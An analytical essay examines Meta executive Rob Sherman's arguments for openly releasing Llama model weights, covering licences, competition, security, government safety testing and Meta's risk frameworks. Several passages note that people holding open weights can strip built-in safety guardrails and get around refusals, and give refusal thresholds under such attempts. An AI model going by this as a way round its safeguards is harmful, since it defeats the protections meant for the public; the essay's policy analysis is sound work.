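# Rob Sherman's public case for openly releasing Meta's Llama model weights

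## Who Rob Sherman is and what Meta released

Rob Sherman is vice president for policy and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2023 he has appeared before two committees of the UK Parliament and in a podcast interview to defend Meta's practice of letting the public download Llama, its family of large language models. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models on their own computers and sell access to them. Meta instead gave Llama away. Supporters expect this to give more people access to the technology and to let outsiders inspect it. Critics object that nobody can take back a released model if it turns out to be dangerous.

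Sherman came to the subject through privacy law. ITIF's *Rob Sherman*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists a bachelor's degree in human-computer interaction from the University of Maryland, a law degree from the University of Michigan and work advising technology and media companies at the law firm Covington & Burling. Facebook was one of his clients there, according to IAPP's *Rob Sherman*, an older biography from a privacy professionals' association. He joined Facebook in 2012. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing, he said that he had worked on artificial intelligence for nearly all of his time at the company. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), from a hearing that February, he said that he spent most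 of his time on making Meta's models safe and responsible. The Chair introduced him at that hearing as having represented Meta before governments on six continents.

His part in the decision to release Llama is harder to establish. According to Stackforce's *Rob Sherman*, a first-person career profile on a recruiting site, he defined and carried out the policy framework for the releases. Such a profile is weak evidence, and neither the ITIF biography nor the Chair's introduction mentions this role. The public record does support the claim that he explained the policy to legislators on Meta's behalf.

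### What it means to release weights

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that it learns in training. They start more or less random, and the training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The largest LLaMA of 2023 had 65 billion weights, which engineers also call parameters. After training, the weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone who obtains the files can copy them.

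With a closed model, the developer keeps those files. A customer sends a request to the developer's computers, often through an API (a way for one program to call another), and gets an answer back. The developer can log the request, refuse it or filter the answer, and can change the model or close the account at any time. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without going through the developer.

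Meta (2024) described the advantages of open weights in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was gathering views on models with downloadable weights. Users can keep their data on their own premises, which is why builders of medical models such as Meditron want weights they can run next to clinical records. Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model to a particular use, also becomes cheaper and more flexible. Some closed services offer fine-tuning through an API, so open weights differ from them only in degree on that point and differ more in how much control they give developers. Meta acknowledged that a skilled developer with the model's code could remove its built-in safety guardrails, and that someone could modify the weights to make a model more prone to bias.

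The developer also can't reverse the release. Meta can close its download page, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who has a copy can make more. In the same comments, the company said that the provider of an open model "can't issue patches" as the maker of traditional software can. The provider can publish an improved version, but this helps only the people who install it, and anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it, flaws included.

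### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta announced the first Llama model, then written LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way to help researchers who lacked the computing power to study such systems. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Meta licensed the model only for noncommercial research and granted access case by case.

Those limits lasted only days. Someone posted the model to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and by 8 March Fortune (2023) was reporting that anyone could download it, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished.

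On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They accepted much of the case for openness, writing that full access to a model allows research and testing that closed systems do not readily permit, and that concentrating the technology in a few firms could stifle competition. But they complained that Meta seemed to have released LLaMA without any meaningful assessment of what would happen if it spread, although wide distribution was foreseeable. They argued that a developer can update a centralised model when people abuse it, whereas bad actors would always have LLaMA.

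They sent Zuckerberg nine questions and asked him to reply by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had put in place to prevent a leak, and what it had done since to trace copies of the model and how they were used. They also asked what Meta had done in training to keep the model from assisting fraud, self-harm and cybercrime, whether it had considered offering access through an API or a restricted environment on its own computers, and whether it had a rule for deciding when a model was too capable to publish. Two more questions were about the use of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users' data in AI research.

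The senators had little evidence of actual harm from LLaMA at that point. They cited people who had used it to automate conversations on the dating service Tinder, and Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA, which its makers had withdrawn after it gave false and troubling answers. They also reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. Because that comparison was between a finished consumer product and a research model, it is better evidence of how little safety training Meta had given LLaMA than of a problem with open weights themselves. The point about permanence doesn't depend on any of these examples, and peers raised it again when they questioned Sherman five months later.

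Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the letter, this time for commercial as well as research use. Developers could download the weights from Meta or use the model through cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS. Meta also published documentation, guidance for developers and an acceptable use policy. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Fortune (2024) judged that the Llama family had by then mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Meta's later releases, including Muse Glimmer in August 2026, have other names.

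### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta and Sherman both call these releases open source. In software, the term has a fairly settled meaning: anyone may use, study, change and share the code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, disputes Meta's use of the term because of the terms of the Llama licences.

Everyone who accepts the Llama 2 licence also accepts Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits using the model to break the law, plan activities that risk death or bodily harm, deliberately deceive people, or discriminate unlawfully in employment, credit or housing. Hardly anyone would defend those uses, but an open source licence doesn't restrict what people use the software for, and leaves such uses to criminal and civil law.

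A second term of Meta's Llama 2 licence applies to companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. They must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion. On the day of the release, Fortune (2023) quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought it would be exciting to see machine learning products reach a scale at which the clause mattered; ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million users. But the clause counts users of all products from a company and its affiliates, whether or not they use AI, so a firm with a popular search engine or phone could exceed the threshold before building anything on Llama. A start-up that passes 700 million users a year after the release keeps its rights to that version. The wording is consistent with Meta wanting small developers to build on its model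 without giving it to its largest competitors for free.

Meta also barred licensees from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. It later relaxed this term. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows the ban in the Llama 3 text and struck out for Llama 3.1. The 700 million threshold remains in the licences for Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2.

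Meta does not publish Llama's training data. On 22 August 2024 the Open Source Initiative issued a draft standard for open source AI that would require developers to release the weights, the source code and enough information about the training data for others to copy the model. Llama failed on the data and on its licence restrictions, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*. Sherman has said little about the data. When Lord Foster of Bath asked him in 2023 whether Meta had trained its models on copyrighted material, he replied that he was "not the right person to address the question of specific data".

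In its March 2024 comments to the NTIA, Meta argued that openness lies on a spectrum and that a developer should decide separately how much of each component (weights, code, data) to share. Sherman had made a similar point to the Lords committee four months earlier, when he recommended thinking of release "along a continuum". In the comments, Meta used "open" to mean responsibly making models and their weights publicly available for research and commercial purposes. It justified withholding the data on the grounds that fine-tuning a model doesn't require the original training set and that publishing it could expose personal information. At a conference in December 2024, another Meta executive, Manohar Paluri, called the whole debate over open and closed models "ridiculous" (Hays, 2024, *The debate over open versus closed AI models is 'ridiculous'*).

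The spectrum argument is right that a model with public weights and private data differs both from one behind an API and from one that a stranger could rebuild from scratch. But it gives no reason to call the middle case open source. Meta quoted Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on the "gradient of openness". In the same passage, Hugging Face explained that it tends to speak of "open science" and "open access" because the meaning of open source for AI is still unsettled. "Open-weight model" is the more exact name for Llama, since it means that the public can download the weights, without specifying what the licence allows.

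Sherman has used the term "open source" more broadly than the licences support. He told the Lords committee that "by open sourcing" LLaMA 1 Meta had enabled others to run the model on a laptop. But Meta had offered LLaMA 1 only to researchers it approved, for noncommercial use, and the public obtained it through the leak.

### The record of Sherman's statements

Almost all of Sherman's public remarks on Llama come from two parliamentary hearings. The first, on 14 November 2023, was part of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. Sherman appeared with Owen Larter of Microsoft, and members questioned both men about open and closed models. His evidence at this hearing is the fullest statement of his case, covering access for small firms, security, transparency and his objection to government licensing of models. The published transcript is a corrected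 version.

The record is thin between that hearing and the next. In July 2024, on the day Zuckerberg published a long letter defending open source AI, an NZ Herald news story cited Sherman only for the figure that companies and individuals had downloaded Llama models 300 million times. The reporter paraphrased him, and download counts overstate the number of users, since one developer may download several versions. The other source is a podcast from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. *How Meta Thinks About Personalization and Privacy* (Tews, 2025), published on 28 May 2025, is an edited and abridged transcript of it. Most of the conversation concerns social media feeds and advertising. Towards the end, Sherman talks about LlamaCon, Meta's first conference for Llama developers, and about small education and sign language projects that outsiders had built on the model,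 but the interviewer did not press him on risk.

Sherman gave evidence at the second hearing, before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, on 25 February 2026, alongside Ginny Badanes of Microsoft. The inquiry was about human rights and the regulation of AI, so Llama came up only briefly, first when Sherman compared open models to "a glass box instead of a black box" and later when he described how government institutes had used Llama in joint safety tests. Parliament published the transcript before he or the committee's members had a chance to correct it, so his exact words there deserve more caution than those of 2023.

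## Access, competition and faster innovation

At the November 2023 hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, the Bishop of Leeds asked Sherman whether open or closed models offered the better balance between innovation and risk. Sherman began by saying that if building a large language model takes a large data centre, very few companies in the world will have the chance. Releasing the weights gives small businesses and researchers a model they could not have trained themselves. He argued that they then improve it, so the technology moves faster than it would if "a small number of people at one company or a few companies" did all the work. Meta benefits from those improvements too, so the policy was "not only altruistic", he said.

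Earlier in the hearing he had described someone running an Instagram shop from a flat in London, who could use a language model to answer customers' questions where a larger business would hire a team. This is an odd example for open weights, because the shopkeeper would almost certainly use a finished chatbot and would not care whether its model was open or closed, as long as it was cheap. The access argument applies better to the firm that builds the chatbot, which may want to alter the model or keep customers' messages on its own computers, and to researchers who need to study the weights directly.

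### What a download saves

Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million GPU hours, according to Meta's model card, the technical summary that came with the weights. A GPU is the type of chip that does the arithmetic in training, and a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. The table assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. Its last two rows are hypothetical uses of the finished weights.

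| Task | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Train Llama 3.1 405B | 30,840,000 | $61.7 million |
| Train the two smaller Llama 3.1 models | 8,460,000 | $16.9 million |
| Run the 405B model on eight GPUs for a year | 70,080 | $140,160 |
| Fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs for a day | 192 | $384 |

At $3 per GPU hour, training the largest model would cost $92.5 million. Neither figure covers salaries, data or failed experiments. Time is also an obstacle. The Stack reported that Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would take about 80 days to complete the 30.84 million GPU hours. A firm with 100 of these chips would need about 35 years.

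Sherman's first premise therefore looks sound, and the case for it was growing stronger when he spoke. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), published after the hearings, cites an estimate from the research group Epoch that within three years a state-of-the-art model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop.

The second premise holds best for small models. Almost any business can afford a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning, though the small model is much less capable than the large one. According to NVIDIA, the 405B model fits on a single server with eight of the company's H200 chips, a newer type than the H100. A medium-sized company can afford to run such a server all year, but the shop in the flat can't. Most small users of a large open-weight model will rent it from a cloud provider, so they will still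 be using someone else's computers. But they can choose between providers, because several can host the same weights and compete on price.

### Outside developers and Meta's own interest

Sherman cited LLaMA 1 as evidence that outsiders speed up the technology. The model had needed a great deal of computing power, but later it ran on a laptop. "That is not something we did," he told the committee, crediting the community with the change.

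Much of the saving came from quantisation, which means storing each weight less precisely. The smallest LLaMA model had about 7 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 14 gigabytes of memory, more than many laptops have free, but at 4 bits they take up only 3.5. The model loses some accuracy but keeps most of its ability. In March 2023 an independent programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published llama.cpp, a program that used quantisation to run LLaMA on a MacBook. Quantisation requires access to the weights, so nobody outside Meta could have done this through an API.

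The example shows that outsiders can make a valuable improvement quickly. Whether they speed up progress in the technology as a whole is harder to tell, because we can't observe what would have happened if Meta had kept LLaMA closed. The laptop work made an existing model cheaper to run but did not make it more capable. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of its own chips, which no group of volunteers could have done. The committee found in its 2024 report that open models still lagged behind the best closed ones on a broad range of tests.

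That gap has since narrowed. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. One would expect the gap to narrow if Sherman were right about the community, but heavy spending by the companies that train open-weight models would also narrow it.

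Sherman gave the laptop example in reply to the bishop, who had asked whether Meta's main motive was to benefit the company or society. He began by saying that the policy could serve both "if we are doing it right". He explained that people use Meta's services more when they have better tools for making things to share there. In 2024, Zuckerberg gave a fuller account of the company's commercial interest. This commercial motive makes the policy more believable than altruism would, since a company can be expected to do what is profitable. It also makes the policy conditional, and small developers have no claim on the next model if Meta decides that publishing it no longer helps its platforms.

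### Licensing or audit

At the same hearing, Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked Owen Larter of Microsoft what regulation he wanted. Larter thought existing laws and regulators would be enough for applications, such as a system that helps decide who gets a loan. He proposed a licensing regime for frontier models more capable than those of 2023. A developer would have to show that it had tested the model thoroughly, including by red teaming (deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully), and had dealt with the risks it found. It would also have to protect the model against theft. Larter also wanted licences for the operators of the supercomputers that train and run such models.

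Sherman said that he broadly agreed with Larter but questioned licensing. He said companies the size of Microsoft or Meta could cope with a rule requiring advance approval, but the overhead would be too much for smaller companies, so licensing would limit competition. He preferred a rule of the kind then under discussion in the EU. Developers would have to assess a model and document the assessment before releasing it, with further obligations if the model crossed a certain threshold, but they would not need a government's permission. Harding compared this to company accounts, which companies must prepare to a clear standard but the government does not sign off. Sherman agreed and said a regulator could "come behind" and check the work.

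Sherman's objection fits poorly with his first premise. Larter wanted licences only for models more capable than those of the day. If such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, licensing adds little to the cost, and the small firms Sherman had in mind would not have trained one anyway. The objection is somewhat stronger if the threshold stays fixed while training gets cheaper, or if a firm that fine-tunes a licensed model needs its own licence. Larter's outline left both possibilities open.

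Meta also had a more direct reason to resist licensing, which Sherman did not mention. A developer can hardly protect a model against theft while offering it for download. Larter told the committee that open release "may likely not be appropriate" for highly capable models that pose significant risks, so a licence on his terms could have stopped Meta from openly releasing its most capable models. Microsoft had much less to lose because it was backing OpenAI, which kept its best models closed. Each man recommended the kind of rule that suited his employer. Either could still be right, but this is a reason to judge the proposals on their merits and not on the witnesses' stated concern for small firms.

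The comparison with accounts also has a weakness. A company can correct its accounts after an auditor finds an error, but a regulator who finds after release that a developer's assessment was careless can only punish the developer, not recover the weights. Checking after release works reasonably well for closed models, which the developer can withdraw, and worst for the open-weight releases Sherman was defending.

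### The Lords committee's answer

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024 and accepted much of the competition argument. It found that open models tend to be cheaper and more accessible, and that a market of closed models would lead to overreliance, single points of failure and concentrated power. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had told the committee that open-source software allowed Google to compete with Microsoft. Another witness, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which releases open models, said that weak competition policy had left the world with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

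The peers asked the government to make market competition an explicit goal of its AI policy, but they declined to favour open models over closed ones. They also asked it to avoid rules that stifle "low-risk open access model providers". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, had put a similar limit on his own support for openness. He told the peers that he would be very much in favour of open models if they could be frozen at their existing abilities, but that he worried about the next generation.

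The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee also examined regulatory capture, the danger behind Sherman's objection to licensing. Capture occurs when rules come to serve the companies they govern, for instance by keeping new competitors out. The committee called this risk "real and growing". It can result from lobbying, or from officials knowing too little about the technology and relying on a few companies for advice. The peers saw a risk of capture from both open and closed developers. They pointed out that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had formed one industry group while Meta and IBM backed another, and that both camps wanted rules that favoured them. They recommended that officials measure how new policies affect competition, invite outside criticism and consult on proposed technical standards.

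The committee took a position on regulation between those of the two witnesses. It wanted accredited private auditors to check AI developers much as they check financial accounts, which is close to what Harding and Sherman had discussed. It also thought it naïve to rely on voluntary agreements in the long run, and called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. The government would be able to suspend a release before the weights were public, which Sherman's version did not provide for. The peers added that the tests must not create undue barriers to the market, "particularly to open access providers".

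### Competitors or dependants

Having a model's weights does not make a company a rival to the firm that trained it. A start-up that fine-tunes Llama can compete with other chatbot makers, but it depends on Meta for the next base model. The Llama licences reinforced this dependence by excluding Meta's largest competitors and, for a time, by forbidding the use of Llama to improve other language models. The Lords committee thought it plausible that a few of the largest models would power many smaller ones, much as a few companies already dominate other digital markets.

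A start-up that builds on Llama depends on Meta less than a customer depends on a closed service. Meta can't switch off a copy that the start-up has already downloaded or start charging for it, so the start-up risks losing only future versions. A less obvious harm falls on companies that might have trained their own base models, because it is hard to sell something that a richer firm gives away. Free weights may well increase competition among firms that build products while reducing it among firms that train models, a distinction Sherman didn't make when he spoke of competition.

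By 2026 the most detailed evidence on these points concerned Chinese models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published an investigation of three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. The Republican chairmen wrote that businesses from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. Their account of these benefits is more persuasive because they meant it as a warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news summary of the investigation, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and its assistant handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts.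 Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

Three case studies cannot measure the whole market. Good measurements are scarce because people who download weights don't have to tell anyone how they use them, and the chairmen themselves found much of the use hard to track. The three companies are also far larger than the businesses Sherman described. Munga (2026) looks at developers closer to those Sherman wanted to help, arguing in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers choose between models based on affordability, access and agency.

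The low prices have causes besides openness. The chairmen wrote that Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. They also accused major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities, a method known as distillation. If so, part of the apparent advantage of open weights comes from subsidies or from savings made at American companies' expense. But a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own or rented servers pays the model's developer nothing, regardless of who paid for training.

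Anysphere shows that a company can compete while depending on a supplier. The House Select Committee on China noted that Anysphere had reportedly built Composer 2, Cursor's own model, on an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The weights let Anysphere build its own model without the expense of training one from scratch, but left it relying on Moonshot or another supplier for a successor. The terms of access can also change. The chairmen reported that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, much as Meta's do, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

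How much this matters depends on how easily a company can switch models. Werdmuller (2026), in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, argues that little besides brand loyalty keeps customers with a model, since a developer can swap one API for another and keep the same prompt. The House chairmen wrote that replacing a model can take months. Both can be right about different users. A firm that sends ordinary requests to a model can switch quickly, but the customisation Sherman's argument recommends makes switching harder, because a firm that has fine-tuned a model on its own data has to repeat the fine-tuning and testing.

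### Open weights without Meta

Hedlin observes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, naming GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. If Meta stopped publishing weights, Airbnb's assistant would keep working. Sherman's access argument therefore no longer depends on Meta, which strengthens the general case for open weights and weakens any claim that small developers need Meta in particular.

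Meta could still offer an American source of open-weight models. In *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the press release for the investigation, the House Select Committee on China asks whether American firms must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. More than three years after Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use, the chairmen concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted. One of their twelve recommendations, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), is an initiative to build one.

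## Security, scrutiny and the limits of release

Sherman also argues that releasing weights makes AI safer, the more contested part of his case. In 2023 he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that outsiders find flaws a company misses, as they do in the open source software that runs the internet. In February 2026 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an open model is "a glass box instead of a black box" because anyone can inspect it. He added that governments had used Llama to work out how to test models together. These claims are independent and need different evidence.

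### Finding and fixing flaws

Sherman told the peers that the core technology of the internet "is considered secure because it is open source". He said that Meta's experts had tested Llama 2 for privacy, safety and bioweapons risks, and that members of the public whom Meta had not engaged were testing it too.

The argument has a good record in software. A programmer who suspects a flaw in an open source program can read the code and propose a correction for others to check. But openness doesn't guarantee that anybody looks. In its 2024 comments to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, Meta cited Heartbleed as a flaw that the open source community had found and fixed. Heartbleed had been in the public code of a widely used encryption library for about two years before it was found. Meta's list also included Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in processor design.

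Weights are much harder to read than code. Llama 3.1 405B consists of 405 billion numbers, and none of them is an instruction to refuse a request. Outsiders mostly find its flaws by giving it prompts and studying the answers, which they can also do with a closed model. With the weights, they can do this as often as they like, without the developer watching or blocking them. They can also measure what happens inside the model while it produces an answer, though researchers can't yet predict everything a model will do from such measurements.

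Model weights are also harder to repair than code. Meta acknowledged that a code fix can apply everywhere, while a fix to the weights often has to be tailored to the model or requires retraining. It said it had tracked dozens of bugs, requests and improvements that developers had raised since Llama 2's release, and that these had led to changes in the next generation of models. This is evidence that outsiders help, although Meta did not say how many of the reports concerned safety.

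Suppose a model has memorised a woman's home address from its training data and gives it to anyone who asks. If the model is closed, a user may report the problem or the developer may notice it in the logs. The developer can add a filter that day and retrain the model later, and every customer gets the correction at once. But outsiders have to trust the developer's claim that the address is gone from the weights, and if the developer ignores the report, they can do little but complain in public.

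If the developer has released the weights, many more people can search for the address, and any of them can filter it out of their own copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still contain the address, and people who have those copies can learn that it is there once the flaw is publicized.

Old copies of software stay in use too, but people who run a flawed web server have good reason to install the fix, because they are usually among the victims of an attack. A stalker who wants the woman's address has good reason to keep the old model. Sherman's analogy therefore holds fairly well for flaws that hurt the people running a model, such as wrong answers that lose a business its customers, but it fails for flaws that help them hurt someone else, the kind that most worries critics of open release.

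### What the glass box reveals

Sherman used the phrase "glass box" when Sir Desmond Swayne asked whether people have a right to know that AI made a decision affecting them. He said that even people who distrust Meta's disclosures can get the models and understand how they work.

The part about distrust is persuasive. A researcher with the weights can repeat a safety test that Meta says it ran and publish a different result, and Meta can't change the model in the meantime or close the researcher's account. "Understand" is too strong, because a person can see every weight without knowing why the model gave an answer. Meta also withholds the training data, where a researcher would look for the source of a bias.

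Public weights also do little for Swayne. If a lender's Llama-based system turns him down for a loan, he can't learn from the weights what instructions the lender gave the model, what data it processed or whether the lender used it at all. He needs the lender to disclose that information. Sherman made a similar point to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in 2023, when he said that it is possible to publish accounts of how AI systems work whether a release is open or closed.

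### Llama in government tests

At the 2026 hearing Sherman said that "this past year" the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and institutes abroad had used Llama and other models to develop a joint testing method. The published exercise that names Llama is older. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024 on school mathematics problems, a reading test that included unanswerable questions, and questions in fourteen languages.

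The institutes' first scores on the mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, although they were testing the same model on the same benchmark. They shared their code and traced the gap to how each extracted the model's answers and how long it let the model write. After corrections, Singapore measured 96.2%, the UK 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. They deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading test, and scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The model did better in English than in any other language, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili.

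The institutes wrote that they were exploring methods, not trying to produce safety results, and they knew the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy. The exercise supports Sherman's statement that governments learned to test together, but it is not evidence that Llama was safe, because none of the three tests covered weapons, hacking or any other dangerous ability.

A larger exercise in 2025 fits Sherman's description better because it used several models, but the institutes withheld the models' names. It tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. One model handled about 57% of tasks safely in its best language, and the other handled about 35% in its best. Seah, Zheng and colleagues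 (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, identify the first as a larger closed model and the second as a smaller open-weight model, so the gap may reflect size as much as openness.

In the cybersecurity part, too, the institutes were mainly studying how to test. They gave two open models 40 professional-level hacking puzzles and 79 other tasks, most of them easier for the models. Both models did poorly on the professional set. The testers then varied the settings and found that doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce hardly helped. UK AISI also reported that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

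Governments can do this work without open weights, as they did with a closed model in the 2025 exercise. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, according to CAISI (2026). Such tests normally require the developer's cooperation. With open weights, an institute can test without asking, and several institutes can be sure they have the same version, which matters when small differences in method shift a score by five points. The benefit is probably greatest for countries with little influence over American companies, such as Kenya, which took part in the 2025 exercise.

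### The off switch

In 2023 the Bishop of Leeds put the main difficulty to Sherman by quoting Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the government taskforce that became the UK institute. Hogarth had said that a closed system gives a government "something closer to an off switch". Sherman conceded that open source brings "additional challenges", because a developer has to think carefully before releasing a model. He wanted the discussion to move from a general fear of models "being out there" to specific risks and how to measure and reduce them. He said that reducing them might include a more limited release or none at all.

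Later the Chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model as it would any other product. Sherman replied, "It depends on what the technology is and how it is being used." He called assessment before release the main safeguard. He said responsibility after release also falls on deployers, the firms that build a model into a product. Deployers can fine-tune the model for its purpose and filter its output, and Meta had published a guide to help them. He also mentioned acceptable use policies, the terms of the licence and the law.

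Sherman did not give the direct answer to the question, which is that Meta can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. The measures he listed help with careless deployers, since a company with a reputation and customers will usually follow a guide and obey a licence. They do little against someone who means harm, who can leave out the filters and ignore the licence, as whoever leaked the first LLaMA ignored its licence. Courts can punish such a person but can't take back the weights. His answer therefore leaves nearly all the protection against deliberate misuse to the assessment before release.

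Sherman was less careful in 2026, when he praised the UK institute's technical tests to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He said they could show whether a model was dangerous and allow people to "take action to mitigate those risks, withdraw the model or whatever the case is". Meta can withdraw a closed model, but with Llama it can only stop offering new downloads, because it can't recall the copies people already have.

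### Larter's objection and Meta's reply

Owen Larter of Microsoft did not object to most open models, and said that his company released some itself. He was concerned about the next generation of frontier models and those after it. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that someone could deliberately use such a model to carry out a cyberattack or to make a bioweapon more easily. He therefore wanted developers to think very carefully about whether to release such models openly. His case is much stronger given that release is permanent, since a developer can't undo a mistaken release but might correct a mistake about a closed model within days.

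Meta answered this kind of objection in its NTIA comments four months later. It argued that regulators should look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing technology or closed models. Its example was phishing. Criminals sent deceptive messages to steal passwords or money long before language models existed, Meta wrote, and the harm comes only when a recipient acts on the message. Language models can also help detect such messages.

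Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, but the phishing example is weak. If a model lets one criminal write thousands of convincing personal messages in an hour, the added risk comes from the scale. Meta has since adopted this view. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, includes "scaled spear-phishing" among the abilities that could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack.

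The choice of baseline also matters. Once one company has released a model with a dangerous ability, each later company can say, perhaps correctly, that its own release adds almost no risk, even though the releases together raise it. Meta's framework partly guards against this by comparing catastrophic outcomes with what people could do without general-purpose AI. But it also provides for "uplift studies", experiments on how much a model helps people with a task, in which the comparison group may use existing AI models.

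Meta also argued that closed models create "an illusion of security", because thieves or insiders can take the weights, users can get around the safeguards, and only the developer knows enough to limit the damage if a model leaks. Meta had itself lost control of LLaMA within days. The argument shows that a closed model can become public against its developer's wishes, and that a government shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. But it doesn't show that closed and open release are equally risky, since a theft may never happen and a thief may keep the weights private, whereas an open release is certain to make them available to anyone who wants them.

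### Where Meta would stop

Sherman has never argued that Meta should release everything. "We are not dogmatic about this idea of open source," he told the peers, citing a voice generation system he didn't name. Meta's research lab had built it and decided not to release it. In its NTIA comments, Meta described a similar case, Audiobox. It published a demonstration and a paper but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model, partly because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. Meta also held back a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

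These cases illustrate Sherman's "continuum" of release, along which a developer can publish a paper, offer a demonstration, admit selected researchers, sell access through an API or publish the weights. They also show that Meta would withhold a model over an ordinary harm such as impersonation. But Sherman gave the peers no rule for such decisions, and Meta told the NTIA that it weighed business needs as well as risk, so an outsider could not tell which of the two had led Meta to withhold a model.

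Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and Sherman cited it to MPs and peers a year later. In it, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the risk couldn't be reduced. The test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and the Center for AI Policy objected, in a piece titled *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework*, that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. Meta replaced the framework on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Sherman's evidence.

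| Risk level | What puts a model there, in the 2026 version | Measure in 2025 | Measure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
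| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to one | Release | Deploy |

The new version is stricter about what counts as dangerous, since a model needs only to be "a material factor" in a catastrophe. But it now lets Meta proceed at any risk level, provided Meta has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk of deployment to moderate or lower.

Meta sets numerical thresholds for some of the tests. In cybersecurity, it gives a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking puzzles. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta treats it as high risk and won't deploy it until it has taken harder tests. Breaking completely into a simulated company network without setting off an alarm, for example, would confirm the high rating. For biological weapons, Meta's illustrative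 standard is that a model must refuse or safely answer a set of dangerous questions at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% when testers use a typical range of techniques to get around its safeguards.

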